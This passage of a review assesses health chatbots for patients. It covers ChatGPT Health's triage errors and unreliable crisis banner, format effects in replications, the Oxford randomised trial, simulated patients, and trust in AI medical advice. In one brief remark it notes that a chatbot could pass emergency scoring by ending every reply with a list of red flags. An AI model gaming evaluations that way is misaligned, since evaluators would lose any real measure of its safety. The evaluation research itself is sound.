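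The under-triage rate also depends on which cases the doctors classed as clear emergencies. They treated suspected appendicitis and bleeding from the stomach as edge cases, for which they accepted either C or D. ChatGPT Health chose C, the less urgent option, in 73% of its responses to edge cases of this kind, and none of those choices counted as errors. If the doctors had treated the asthma case the same way, the under-triage rate for clear emergencies would have been 5 of 32, or 16%. The raised carbon dioxide is a strong reason to insist on D in the version of the asthma case with findings, but C is easier to defend in the version without it.

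### Over-triage, remarks from friends and the crisis banner

In 83 of 128 responses (64.8%) about patients who could safely stay at home, ChatGPT Health recommended more urgent care than they needed. It mostly suggested an ordinary appointment and never sent these patients to an emergency department. The four complaints were a sore throat, harmless extra heartbeats, blood in the urine after exercise, and bright red rectal bleeding in a young adult.

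The product over-triaged in 34% of these responses when the message included test results and in 95% when it did not. It advised home care every time for the man with a sore throat who had a negative strep test and a normal white cell count. Without those results, it told him to see a doctor in 13 of 16 responses, often because he might have strep throat. It is debatable whether that is an error, because the researchers kept the same reference answer after removing the test that made home care look safe. For these four complaints, the 95% is more relevant than the 65% to someone at home without test results. The tendency to over-triage matches that of the early LLMs in Kopka and colleagues' review, which rarely recommended self-care.

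Half of the 16 variants included a remark from someone else, such as a friend saying it was nothing serious. In edge cases, the share of responses that differed from the product's usual advice was 3.3% (8 of 240) without a remark and 13.3% (32 of 240) with one. The abstract attributes this increase to family or friends playing symptoms down, but some of the remarks were false alarms, and only 21 of the 40 differing responses recommended less urgent care than usual. Of the 32 that followed a remark, 30 stayed within the range the doctors accepted. In the clear cases that needed care within 48 hours or sooner, under-triage was slightly less common with a remark (13.4%) than without one (17.9%), a difference that chance could explain.

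Race and sex had no detectable effect, but the test was too small to rule one out. Under-triage was 17.0% for Black patients and 14.3% for white patients, and the data are consistent with a rate for Black patients anywhere from 8 points lower to 14 points higher than for white patients.

The study also tested whether ChatGPT Health responds to suicidal thoughts by showing its "Help is available" banner, which links to 988, the American crisis line. The team used seven scenarios, again in two versions with 16 variants each, and the banner appeared in 41 of 224 responses. In Mount Sinai's press release *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), Nadkarni said the banner appeared more reliably for lower-risk patients than for those who said how they might harm themselves.

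The counts in the supplement to Ramaswamy and colleagues' paper do not support an inverse relationship between the banner and clinical severity. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses when the patient had named a method (17%) and in 25 of 128 when the patient had not (20%). One scenario accounted for 23 of those 25. In their reply to the peer reviewers, Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote that they had found no systematic relationship between the banner and severity.

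The banner was unreliable, however, so a person in crisis could not count on seeing the phone line. For one man who had named a method, it appeared in all 16 responses when he described only his symptoms, and in none when the message also included normal blood tests. In another scenario, it appeared more often when the message included test results. It never appeared in ten of the 14 vignettes. Every reply to the first man, with or without the banner, told him to see a doctor within 24–48 hours.

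The confidence scores were little help in spotting errors. They averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones, and even that small gap seems to be because some vignettes were easier than others. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested newer chatbots on 112 psychiatric vignettes and found the same problem. The chatbots under-triaged emergencies 23 times and reported high confidence every time.

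### The same cases in other formats

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the 51.6% was due to the prompt. ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia, where they work, so they tested general-purpose models directly. Their results cannot show how often ChatGPT Health fails.

The first experiment tested five models on 17 scenarios written with the help of LLMs. The models chose the right triage level in 63.6% of cases with an exam-style prompt like the original one, and in 70.1% when they answered patient-style messages in free text. The format made a large difference in one asthma case. When the models had to pick a letter, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in 4 of 25 runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. In free text, all three recommended it in all 25 runs. Two Claude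 models were right in every run of this case in both formats.

An earlier version of the paper concluded that the test's format, rather than the models' capability, caused the failures. The team narrowed that conclusion after a second experiment. They tested six models (GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro) on the 60 vignettes that Ramaswamy and colleagues had released, using the basic variant, which describes a white man with no remark from a friend and no obstacle to care. Each vignette appeared in its original wording and in a rewrite with the same facts in a patient's voice. The models answered each wording both by choosing a letter and in free text, making four formats in all. Two LLM judges converted the free-text answers to the A–D scale.

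Across all 60 vignettes, the formats made little difference. With the original wording, the models scored 81.8% when choosing a letter and 80.6% in free text. With the patient's wording, they scored 84.4% and 78.7%. ChatGPT Health had scored 80.0% on the same 60 prompts.

The differences were much larger for the four emergency vignettes. The table shows how many responses sent the patient to the emergency department. Where a cell has two numbers, the two judges disagreed.

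| Emergency vignette | ChatGPT Health, original prompt | Six models, original prompt | Six models, original wording, free text | Six models, patient's wording, free text | Six models, patient's wording, letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with findings | 11 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 1 or 5 of 6 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
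| Asthma, with findings | 3 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 5 or 6 of 6 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 1 of 16 | 4 of 12 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| **Under-triage rate** | **51.6%** | **16.7%** | **35.4%** | **50.0%** | **20.8%** |

The row for asthma with findings is the best evidence against ChatGPT Health. With the original prompt, all six models recommended the emergency department for this man in every run, so having to answer with a letter cannot alone explain why ChatGPT Health usually did not. The product ran on GPT-5 mini, a small, weaker model, which is a plausible reason for the failure, though the product's settings could also have contributed.

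The row for asthma without findings is harder to interpret, because every system in every format usually recommended less urgent care than the reference answer. Either all the systems make the same mistake or the reference answer is too strict. A doctor on Fraile Navarro's team reviewed one free-text reply to this vignette without seeing the judges' scores, and thought that the reply recommended C and that C was appropriate. This was only one doctor's view, whereas the reference answer came from three doctors who had worked from guidelines.

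Fraile Navarro and colleagues say that their 16.7% should be compared with ChatGPT Health's record on the same four basic prompts, where it made one error (25%). That comparison makes the product look better than it should, because ChatGPT Health sent the man with asthma and no findings to the emergency department in only one of the 16 variants of his case, which happened to be the basic one.

### Why free text helped in one experiment and hurt in the other

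The two experiments used different cases. In the first, the models recommended emergency care outright for the team's own asthma case when they answered freely. In the second, they never did so for the released asthma case without findings when it was in the patient's wording. The first experiment also changed several things at once. Its free-text messages left out the background instructions used in the exam-style prompts, and some also left out measurements. The second kept the facts fixed and varied the wording and the answer format separately.

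The scale also affects the result because it has no level for "today". Advice to see someone within hours falls between C, which allows a wait of up to two days, and D, which means leaving now. In the second experiment, the models often wrote "be seen today" in free text, which the judges scored as C, but chose D when they had to pick a letter. All of the free-text under-triage in the patient's wording was "today" advice scored as C. In the first experiment, however, three models wrote that the man needed emergency care and then chose a lower letter.

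Each format produced a new response, so Fraile Navarro and colleagues can't establish that the advice stayed the same and only the score changed. They acknowledge this, but in places they write as if they had established it. Some of the gap between 50% and 21% may be a real difference in what the models recommended. The two letter formats also differ in more than wording, because the original prompt asked for an explanation and the letter-only format banned one. The replication has the same weakness as the original study, since all its emergency rates come from the same four vignettes, and with the original prompt all eight errors came from one of them.

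### Scoring advice that contains an "if"

By a rough keyword count, about 60% of the free-text answers made at least part of their advice depend on information the model did not have. The typical advice to the man with symptoms of ketoacidosis was to check his glucose and ketones now, see someone today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he couldn't check them. If he followed these steps, he would reach the right place quickly.

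The judges had to score the main recommendation and ignore its conditions, so they tended to record "see someone today" as C. That puts a careful plan in the same category as advice to book an appointment for the day after tomorrow. Giving full credit to any reply that mentions the emergency department would be no better, because a chatbot could then pass every emergency by ending each reply with a list of red flags, as ChatGPT-5.5 nearly did for the dizzy user in Hua and colleagues' test.

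A frightened patient has to decide which part of such an answer is the main recommendation, and that can be difficult. The two judges read the same six replies to the original wording of the ketoacidosis case. One judge thought that one reply recommended emergency care, and the other thought that five did. Across all four emergencies in that format, the under-triage rate is 46% according to the first judge and 25% according to the second.

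The doctor on the team reviewed 24 free-text replies, chosen to include many difficult ones. Of these, 23 had a usable rating, and the doctor rated 20 of them safe. The doctor then re-examined 15 disputed replies and always agreed with at least one judge about what the reply recommended. But the doctor's own choice of care level fell within the reference range for only six of the 15. Much of the apparent error in these replies therefore came from doctors disagreeing about the right answer. The sample is too small and too selective to show that free-text advice is safe in general.

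### OpenAI's objection and the missing retest

OpenAI rejected the study's conclusion. A spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?*, the company said it had built the product for continuing conversations, in which users add context and ask follow-up questions, and was limiting access while it worked on safety. Because access was limited, Mount Sinai's figure of 40 million daily users within weeks of launch is unlikely to be for ChatGPT Health alone. It probably covers health questions across all of ChatGPT.

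Ramaswamy and colleagues answered the point about conversation by arguing that their vignettes were complete and clearly written, so a product that fails on them is unlikely to do better with the partial accounts that real patients give. Their own results make this less certain. ChatGPT Health made no errors on ketoacidosis when it had only the symptoms, but five when it also had the blood tests. In some of those five responses, it treated a normal potassium level as reassuring. Across both emergencies, under-triage was 47% without findings and 56% with them. This difference could easily be chance, but it gives no sign that less information made the advice worse.

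The evidence for OpenAI's objection is no stronger, although a follow-up question about ketones could well have corrected the advice. In Srirag and colleagues' simulated nurse conversations, models became no more accurate as patients revealed more, and the simulated users in *SIM-UT* talked chatbots into less urgent advice. Reassurance from a friend can also make some models' advice less urgent. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested all 16 variants of the ketoacidosis case without findings. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care in all eight variants without a friend's remark but in only one of the eight with the remark, while GPT-5.2 recommended it in all 16.

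Neither team tested a chatbot in a conversation. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call such a test the most important missing experiment and suggest writing the patient's answers in advance. If the chatbot asked the man with diabetes for his ketone reading, researchers would give the scripted answer, then score the chatbot's advice at the end of the conversation. Every chatbot would be tested on the same patient, and one that asked good questions would get credit for them.

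The product has changed since January. In July 2026, OpenAI described a successor, Health in ChatGPT, which uses GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI reported that every GPT-5.6 model beat GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, its own test of difficult health tasks, and that doctors had tested the product extensively. OpenAI's health tests assess whether a model sends people to care when it should, but a better overall score doesn't show what the product would now tell the man with asthma. Mount Sinai said in February that the team would keep evaluating new versions, but no retest of the product on these cases seems to have appeared by early December. The team has released every prompt, so anyone with access to the product could repeat the 64 emergency queries in an afternoon.

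## Randomised experiments with members of the public

In a randomised experiment, researchers assign people by chance to different tools and score the decisions they make. The score therefore reflects what people type and what they take from the reply, which a vignette test leaves out. The main experiment of this kind on chatbots comes from the University of Oxford. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 British adults to read medical scenarios, name what might be wrong and choose what to do. Participants with a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as participants who used whatever they would normally use at home, but they were worse at naming a possible illness.

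### How the Oxford experiment worked

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised each one until they agreed on the best course of action: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, then listed the conditions that could explain each scenario. A condition counted as relevant if any of the four listed it.

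The scenarios were based on common conditions, from a cold, hay fever and tinnitus to pneumonia, a clot in the lung and a bleed around the brain. In the brain bleed scenario, participants played a 20-year-old engineering student who suddenly got a severe headache at the cinema. The text also described the student's life and medical history, including details unrelated to the headache, so participants had to decide which facts mattered.

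The team randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the web before it replies) or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had to use it at least once per scenario and did not know which model it was. The control group could use any source, and most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Most people completed two scenarios, and the team collected 600 responses per group.

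Everyone was asked which service they needed and which specific conditions they considered relevant to that choice. Naming one relevant condition was enough for the second answer to count as correct, and wrong guesses carried no penalty. Bean and colleagues had registered the design and analysis plan in advance, but they added the tests of the models without users afterwards to help explain the results.

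### Where the correct answer was lost

The table tracks the correct information from the model to the participant's final answer. For the steps involving participants, the paper's text gives only the best group's result, so the other groups' results are lower.

| Share of responses | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
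| Chatbot mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right disposition | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right disposition | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

Averaged over the three models, a relevant condition appeared in 95% of answers when the model had the full scenario, in 69% of conversations, and in about a third of participants' final answers. The second drop is larger. Breda and colleagues, who cite the Oxford result, attribute the overall drop largely to incomplete or inaccurate information from users. That could explain why a chatbot never mentions a relevant condition, but not why a participant leaves it out after the chatbot has mentioned it.

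Some of the drop from 95% to a third comes from how the researchers measured it, so it overstates how much participants failed to take in. When the researchers tested the models alone, they asked for all the relevant conditions, and a longer list is more likely to contain a correct one. A participant who typed "what should I do?" had not asked for a list, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The comparison with the control group avoids this problem because both groups answered the same question under the same rule.

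### Chatbot users against the control group

The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If a third of chatbot users succeeded, their odds were 0.5 and the control group's were 0.88, which is a success rate of about 47%. The control group was also better at naming the more serious, red-flag conditions, by a factor of 1.57.

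The interval is slightly too narrow because the analysis treated each person's two answers as independent, when they may be similar. Even if every person had got both answers right or both wrong, the interval would widen only to about 1.3 to 2.3, so this result is unlikely to be due to chance.

Participants chose the right disposition, meaning the level of care to seek, 43% of the time overall, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Each chatbot group was within about two percentage points of the control group, with a margin of error of about six points. The study could therefore have missed a modest benefit or harm from using a chatbot, but not a large one.

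Adam Mahdi, who runs the Oxford laboratory behind the study, told Science News that the AI has the medical knowledge but people struggle to get useful advice from it (*Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*). That describes the results for conditions well, but it fits the dispositions less well, since the models alone were right only 56% of the time. Llama 3 alone did not choose dispositions significantly better than the people using it.

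The team has claimed more in public than its data support. In an online summary, Bean and colleagues write that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement. The control group was better at naming conditions, but chatbot users did equally well at deciding where to seek care. The experiment also did not test unaided judgement separately, because control participants chose their own sources. Rebecca Payne, the GP who led the medical side of the study, warned in a University of Oxford announcement that chatbots can fail to recognise when someone needs urgent help. However, all four groups tended to underestimate urgency, including the one without a chatbot. GPT-4o users tended to choose slightly more urgent care than the control group, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

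### What went wrong in the conversations

To find the causes, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. Only seven of those 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. One person with the gallstones scenario left out the location, severity and frequency of the pain, all of which point towards gallstones.

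Thirty conversations are enough to show that a problem exists but give only a rough idea of how common it is, since 16 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to 70%. Interpreting transcripts also takes judgement. In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), two raters assessed some of the longest Oxford conversations using criteria designed for doctors' manner with patients. When a chatbot failed to respond, one rater interpreted this as a technical fault and the other as hostility.

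Some participants asked mainly closed questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress. A chatbot can answer that question correctly without mentioning a dangerous cause. Paruchuri and colleagues found both missing context and leading questions in real health conversations, so these habits are not limited to paid volunteers.

The chatbots also made mistakes. In two cases, they gave a correct answer but added wrong ones as the participant supplied more details. In two others, they focused on a single term that was not central to the case, "pre-eclampsia" in one and "Saudi Arabia" in the other. One chatbot told someone playing a patient in Britain to call an incomplete American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency line. Participants sometimes recovered from such errors, as when one with the kidney stone scenario steered Llama 3 away from a misreading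 and reached the right conclusion.

Even when a relevant condition came up, participants had trouble picking it out. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were on the doctors' lists. Of the conditions participants then gave in their answers, 38.7% were on the lists. Picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions would have given about 34%, so participants were only slightly better than chance at telling good suggestions from bad ones. Without medical knowledge, they probably could not have done much better unless the chatbot had told them which condition was most likely and which was most dangerous. Two participants seem to have relied on the chatbot's manner instead, and one of them said the AI "seemed pretty confident".

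In two of the transcripts, people described the student's headache to GPT-4o. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o correctly told one to seek emergency care, but told the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present this as an example of inconsistent answers to very similar messages.

However, only the person who got the correct advice had said that the headache came on suddenly. A sudden, severe headache is the classic warning sign of a bleed around the brain, so GPT-4o may have responded sensibly to that detail rather than at random. The advice to the first person was still dangerous, because a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis. A doctor would have asked how quickly the pain began. The scenario included the answer, but the participant presumably did not realise that it mattered.

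### Why exam scores did not predict the results

Developers often cite medical exam scores as evidence that a model is fit to answer health questions. MedQA is a widely used set of questions based on medical licensing exams. Bean and colleagues took 236 MedQA questions that mentioned conditions relevant to their scenarios. For each scenario, they compared each model's score on the related questions with the performance of the people who used that model.

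The model's exam score was higher than the score of the people using it in 56 of 60 comparisons, counting conditions and dispositions separately. A high exam score for a scenario did not mean that people would do well on it. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions, but fewer than 20% of the people using it answered correctly.

Like a vignette, an exam question comes with the relevant findings already selected. It also describes them in medical language and gives a short list of answers that includes the right one, so the model only has to choose.

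The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than the size of the gap. Some scenarios had few matching exam questions (six for tinnitus and ten for the brain bleed), so a single answer could move an exam score by 10 to 17 points. Noise on that scale would hide a moderate relationship, but it would not explain why people's results were so far below the exam scores in almost every comparison.

### Why simulated patients did not replace people

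A cheaper alternative is to have a second model play the patient. Bean and colleagues gave GPT-4o each scenario, told it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, and had it consult each of the three chatbots ten times. GPT-4o then answered the same two questions as the human participants.

| Share of correct answers | Models alone | Simulated patients with a chatbot | People with a chatbot |
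|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant condition | 94.9% | 60.7% | under 34.5% |
| Disposition | 56.3% | 57.3% | under 44.2% |

The simulated patients did much better than people, but they were well short of the models working alone at identifying conditions. More than half of the fall from 95% to about a third therefore occurred with no human involved. Conversation seems to lose information even between two models, so the participants were not responsible for the whole fall.

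A simulation that overestimated every score by the same amount could still be useful, because it would show which chatbots and illnesses people score lowest with. Bean and colleagues tested this by fitting a line to the scores for the ten scenarios. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients scored 10 points higher on a scenario, people did too, and a slope of 0 would mean no relationship. For dispositions, the slopes were 0.33 with GPT-4o, 0.31 with Llama 3 and 0.20 with Command R+. For conditions, they were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01 respectively.

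These slopes are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model, but all six are clearly below 1. The slopes for dispositions are low partly because the simulated patients' choices were so uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right disposition or none did. Human results were less extreme, which lowers the slope even if both groups find the same scenarios hard. The team reported no such uniformity for conditions, where the slopes are close to zero.

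The uniformity may help explain why the method failed. Ten runs of one model following one instruction are closer to a single patient interviewed ten times than to ten different patients. The instruction was to use plain language, keep messages short and invent no symptoms. Nothing in it would make the simulated patient lose interest, remember only the first suggestion or already believe the problem is stress. By contrast, one human participant deliberately withheld some information to check the chatbot's suggestions against it.

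Newer models simulate patients more convincingly in some respects. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compares patients simulated by several models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with human actors in consultations about respiratory illness. The models reproduced the clinical content fairly well but differed from the actors in conversational style and emotional expression. The comparison relied on automated measures that nobody had checked against clinicians' judgement. Actors are also easier to match than real patients, because an actor who has studied a case is more orderly than someone who is ill and worried.

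Simulation has been most useful when researchers deliberately make the simulated patients more awkward. In one example from *MedRoundsQA*, the model asks the right questions and diagnoses heart failure when the patient brings up the telling details, but asks generic questions and misses the diagnosis when a patient with the same clinical facts describes the problem vaguely. The simulated users in *SIM-UT* talked chatbots out of correct judgements that a case was an emergency, for example by saying that the bleeding had nearly stopped, that they were in no pain or that the journey to hospital might be wasted.

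These tests reveal faults that developers can fix before anyone gets hurt, and *MedRoundsQA* recommends running them before expensive studies with people. A chatbot that passes them may still fail with real users, who do things that nobody thought to simulate. The Oxford results also give no reason to treat the success rate in simulations as an estimate of the success rate with real users.

### How far the Oxford results apply

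Bean and colleagues collected their data between 21 August and 14 October 2024. All three models are now more than two years old and, unlike many later models, none of them reasoned at length before replying. Bean and colleagues call their results a lower bound on performance, but add that higher test scores may not lead to better results with people. A better model could still help at both points where information was lost, by prompting users to describe the onset of a headache and by making clear which possibility matters most. It could also produce longer replies with more suggestions, which would make the reader's task harder, and only an experiment can show which effect is larger.

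The participants were not ill. They received £2.25 each, and a wrong answer had no consequences for them. Someone with a real headache has a stronger reason to read carefully, but may also be frightened, in pain or hoping to hear that it is nothing. The experiment was easier than real life because every symptom was already on the screen in plain words, but harder because participants had no symptoms of their own to check when a question went beyond the scenario, such as whether the pain gets worse on lying down. The experiment cannot show whether, overall, these differences made the task easier or harder than it would be for someone who was ill.

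The ten conditions were common, and common illnesses are probably easier to find by searching than rare ones, so the control group's advantage might shrink or disappear for a rare disease. At the time of the experiment, search engines made only limited use of AI-written summaries, and people in the control group often ended up on the NHS website. A control group today would see more AI-written answers, so searching would differ less from using a chatbot.

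Dropouts are not a serious concern. After the scenarios had begun, 20 people left the control group and between 25 and 30 left each chatbot group. The team replaced 98 participants whose chatbot had failed to respond, so the results leave out a technical fault that real users sometimes meet.

### Newer models

No published experiment seems to have repeated the Oxford comparison with a model from 2026, so it is unknown whether the gap in accuracy between models and their users has narrowed.

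Results for models tested alone suggest particular caution about advice on whether and where to seek care. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* reports a test of 16 ChatGPT models on 45 vignettes, with ten attempts at each. The best model, o1-mini, was right 78% of the time. Newer models were no better overall, although models that reason before answering recognised more of the self-care cases. These models are also now old.

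A much larger Chinese trial may fill part of the gap. Its registry entry, reproduced by Syfrah (2025), lists 6,360 participants and a completion date of July 2025. Each participant reads one of 48 vignettes, names up to three possible causes and chooses one of four levels of care. They then consult either the DeepSeek chatbot or a search engine and answer again. This allows the trial to measure how much each tool improves a person's first answer, which the Oxford experiment could not. Using 48 vignettes also makes the results depend much less on the peculiarities of any one case.

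No results from the trial seem to have appeared by early December 2026. The researchers exclude anyone who finishes implausibly fast, defined as under 180 seconds in the search group and 360 seconds in the chatbot group. Different limits make sense because a chatbot conversation takes longer, but if the stricter limit removes more careless people from the chatbot group, the chatbot will look better in the results than it is.

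### Chatbots that ask questions

Many proposals for closing the gap focus first on the questions the chatbot asks. In heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, Kerstin Denecke of the Bern University of Applied Sciences argues that a medical chatbot should take a structured history so that it can triage reliably. The best evidence that this helps is still the Fitbit study by Breda and colleagues, in which chatbots that interviewed users were more accurate than one that let users lead the conversation.

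Whether the chatbot asks questions seems to matter more than which questions it asks. Two of the interviewing versions covered the standard points doctors learn to ask about, such as when a symptom began and what makes it worse. Their lists of five conditions included the user's reported diagnosis 77.5% of the time. Two others chose their own questions and included it 72.1% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. All four did significantly better than the user-led version. Every version ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the improvement came from the instructions, not a stronger model.

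Breda and colleagues measured only one of the Oxford experiment's outcomes, whether the right condition came up in the conversation. They did not measure whether users noticed it or chose suitable care, and they had no group that used a search engine. An interview can reveal that the headache started suddenly, but it does not by itself help a user who is then given five possible conditions. The Oxford participants struggled with two.

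Users seem to welcome follow-up questions from a chatbot. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), people in the United States put their own health questions to two Google chatbots. The ordinary one asked a question in 10% of its first replies, and the other did so in 96%. People found the one that asked more questions more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but they had no clear preference between the two for future searches.

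User satisfaction is a poor measure of accuracy, however. In the Oxford experiment, GPT-4o users were more willing than the control group to recommend LLMs for medical questions, even though they made no better decisions. *SIM-UT* gives a reason to expect this. Someone who has just played down a symptom will find a reassuring reply helpful, so users can rate unsafe advice highly.

### A trial in which a symptom checker helped

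In an earlier German trial in March 2024, Kopka and colleagues asked 600 people to each judge one of 27 cases written by real patients. Participants chose between emergency care, seeing a doctor and self-care, then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom checker that asks questions, and chose again.

| Correct choices | Before Ada | After Ada | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
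| All cases | 53.2% | 64.5% | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| Emergencies | 63.6% | 81.8% | 68.2% | 90.9% |
| Cases needing a doctor, not an emergency | 82.8% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| Self-care cases | 13.1% | 36.9% | 16.3% | 8.1% |

Ada's benefit came almost entirely from persuading people that they could safely stay at home. ChatGPT had the opposite effect in those cases. Both tools showed large rises in the figures for emergencies, but neither rise was statistically significant, and the percentages were based on only about 22 people per group.

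In this trial, the researchers entered the cases into both tools themselves and showed participants the results, so no information could be lost through participants describing symptoms badly. ChatGPT received the full case and still did not improve decisions overall. Better questions alone might not have been enough for that version of ChatGPT, because it recommended seeing a doctor too often.

The comparison favours Ada in one respect. Kopka and colleagues chose it because it had been among the best symptom checkers in earlier tests, including one in which it solved 19 of these same 27 cases. The trial therefore shows that people can benefit from a tool that gives good advice on the cases tested, but not that symptom checkers are better than chatbots.

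Kopka and colleagues also interviewed 24 people who had used one of the tools, and the interviews help explain the problem with lists of possible diagnoses. Several participants felt overwhelmed by the number of possibilities and decided to see a doctor quickly. One had been fairly sure that her problem was not urgent, but became confused when ChatGPT listed the worst possibilities first. Ada gives a number for each condition, such as how many people in 100 with these symptoms have it, and participants found this helpful. One said he would go with the most likely condition. The numbers make a list easier to use, but it is risky to decide what care to seek based on the most likely condition.

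## Experiments on trust: when people follow wrong advice and reject right advice

Many of the Oxford participants ignored correct suggestions, which is called under-reliance. To measure both under-reliance and over-reliance, which is following wrong advice, researchers need to know how often people follow advice when it is right and how often they follow it when it is wrong. General trust ratings, such as those from opinion polls, don't measure either rate.

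### Putting a number on trust calibration

Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot about their symptoms. It gives right advice to 80 of them and wrong advice to 20, and 70% of the people in each group follow it.

| | Follow the advice | Reject the advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | 56 | 24 (under-reliance) | 80 |
| Advice is wrong | 14 (over-reliance) | 6 | 20 |

In this group, 14 people trust the chatbot too much and act on wrong advice, while 24 trust it too little and reject right advice. Making everyone more cautious, or less, would reduce one error but increase the other. If people followed the advice half the time, 10 would act on wrong advice and 40 would reject right advice. If they followed it 90% of the time, 18 would act on wrong advice and 8 would reject right advice.

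Both errors become rarer only if people get better at telling right advice from wrong. Suppose the group still follows 70 answers, but 65 of them are right. Over-reliance falls from 14 people to 5, and under-reliance from 24 to 15. A simple score for this ability is the share of right advice people follow minus the share of wrong advice they follow. The group's score rises from 0 (70% minus 70%) to 56 points (81% minus 25%).

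*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) measured how often community health workers in India trusted right and wrong advice from chatbots. In clear-cut cases, they trusted 90.5% of the right advice and 9.1% of the wrong advice from a chatbot styled as the health department, a gap of 81.4 points. They preferred a chatbot styled as a friend and colleague, but accepted its advice less critically. Some said the official style was unfamiliar, which made them stop and compare the advice with what they knew. Most patients have much less medical knowledge to compare it with, so the gap would probably be much smaller for the public.

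The score treats all errors as equally bad, although following false reassurance may do far more harm than following a needless alarm, which may waste an afternoon. In many experiments, it also counts people as following advice when they would have made the same choice without it. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking participants to decide both before and after they see the advice.

### Poor answers that readers trusted

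*People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, NEJM AI, 2025) is the best-known evidence of over-reliance on medical answers. A 2024 preprint, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, describes the same experiments. The team took 150 patients' questions and doctors' replies from the website HealthTap and had an LLM answer the same questions.

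Four doctors judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing yes, maybe or no. An answer counted as high accuracy if no doctor said no and at most two said maybe. It counted as low accuracy if most of the doctors said maybe or no. Of the answers, 56% were high accuracy and 44% low. The team then picked 30 answers of each kind and 30 replies from doctors, and recruited 300 people for three experiments. In the first two, each participant read ten randomly chosen questions with one reply to each.

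In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each reply. They were right about half the time, no better than chance, yet rated their confidence at nearly 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. In the second, participants rated the replies without knowing who had written them. They found the high-accuracy AI answers more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' replies, and rated the low-accuracy ones about as highly as the doctors'. They also said they would be likely to follow the low-accuracy answers, including by seeking unnecessary medical attention.

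Shekar and colleagues show that people can find a poor answer convincing, but the answers grouped as "low accuracy" were not always wrong. The group included answers that one doctor called accurate and three called maybe accurate, and a participant who trusted one of these may have made no serious mistake. The doctors' replies were also a weak standard for comparison because some were terse or garbled, including one that began "2 difficulties with: this question".

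One question shows how hard the task was. Someone asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explained that the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, and described the drain that treats it. The AI said surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. The AI's reply is easier to read and sounds suitably cautious, and a lay reader could not tell from it that the AI had missed the likely cause.

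### The same advice under different labels

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, found what looks like the opposite. In two studies, they showed 2,280 people the same four exchanges about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. ChatGPT had drafted the replies, and a doctor had checked and edited them. The researchers told some participants that a doctor had written the advice, others that an AI had, and others, correctly, that a doctor had worked with an AI.

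Participants rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when they believed an AI was involved, even alongside a doctor. In the second study, with 1,230 people representative of the British population in age, gender and ethnicity, they were also less willing to follow it. These effects were small. In the first study, reliability ratings differed by 0.28 standard deviations between the doctor and AI labels. This means a random person who saw the doctor label would rate the advice more reliable than a random person who saw the AI label about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference.

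A doctor had checked all the advice, so the lower willingness to follow it is a step towards under-reliance. Reis and colleagues included no wrong advice, so they could not test whether the AI label would also have protected people from errors.

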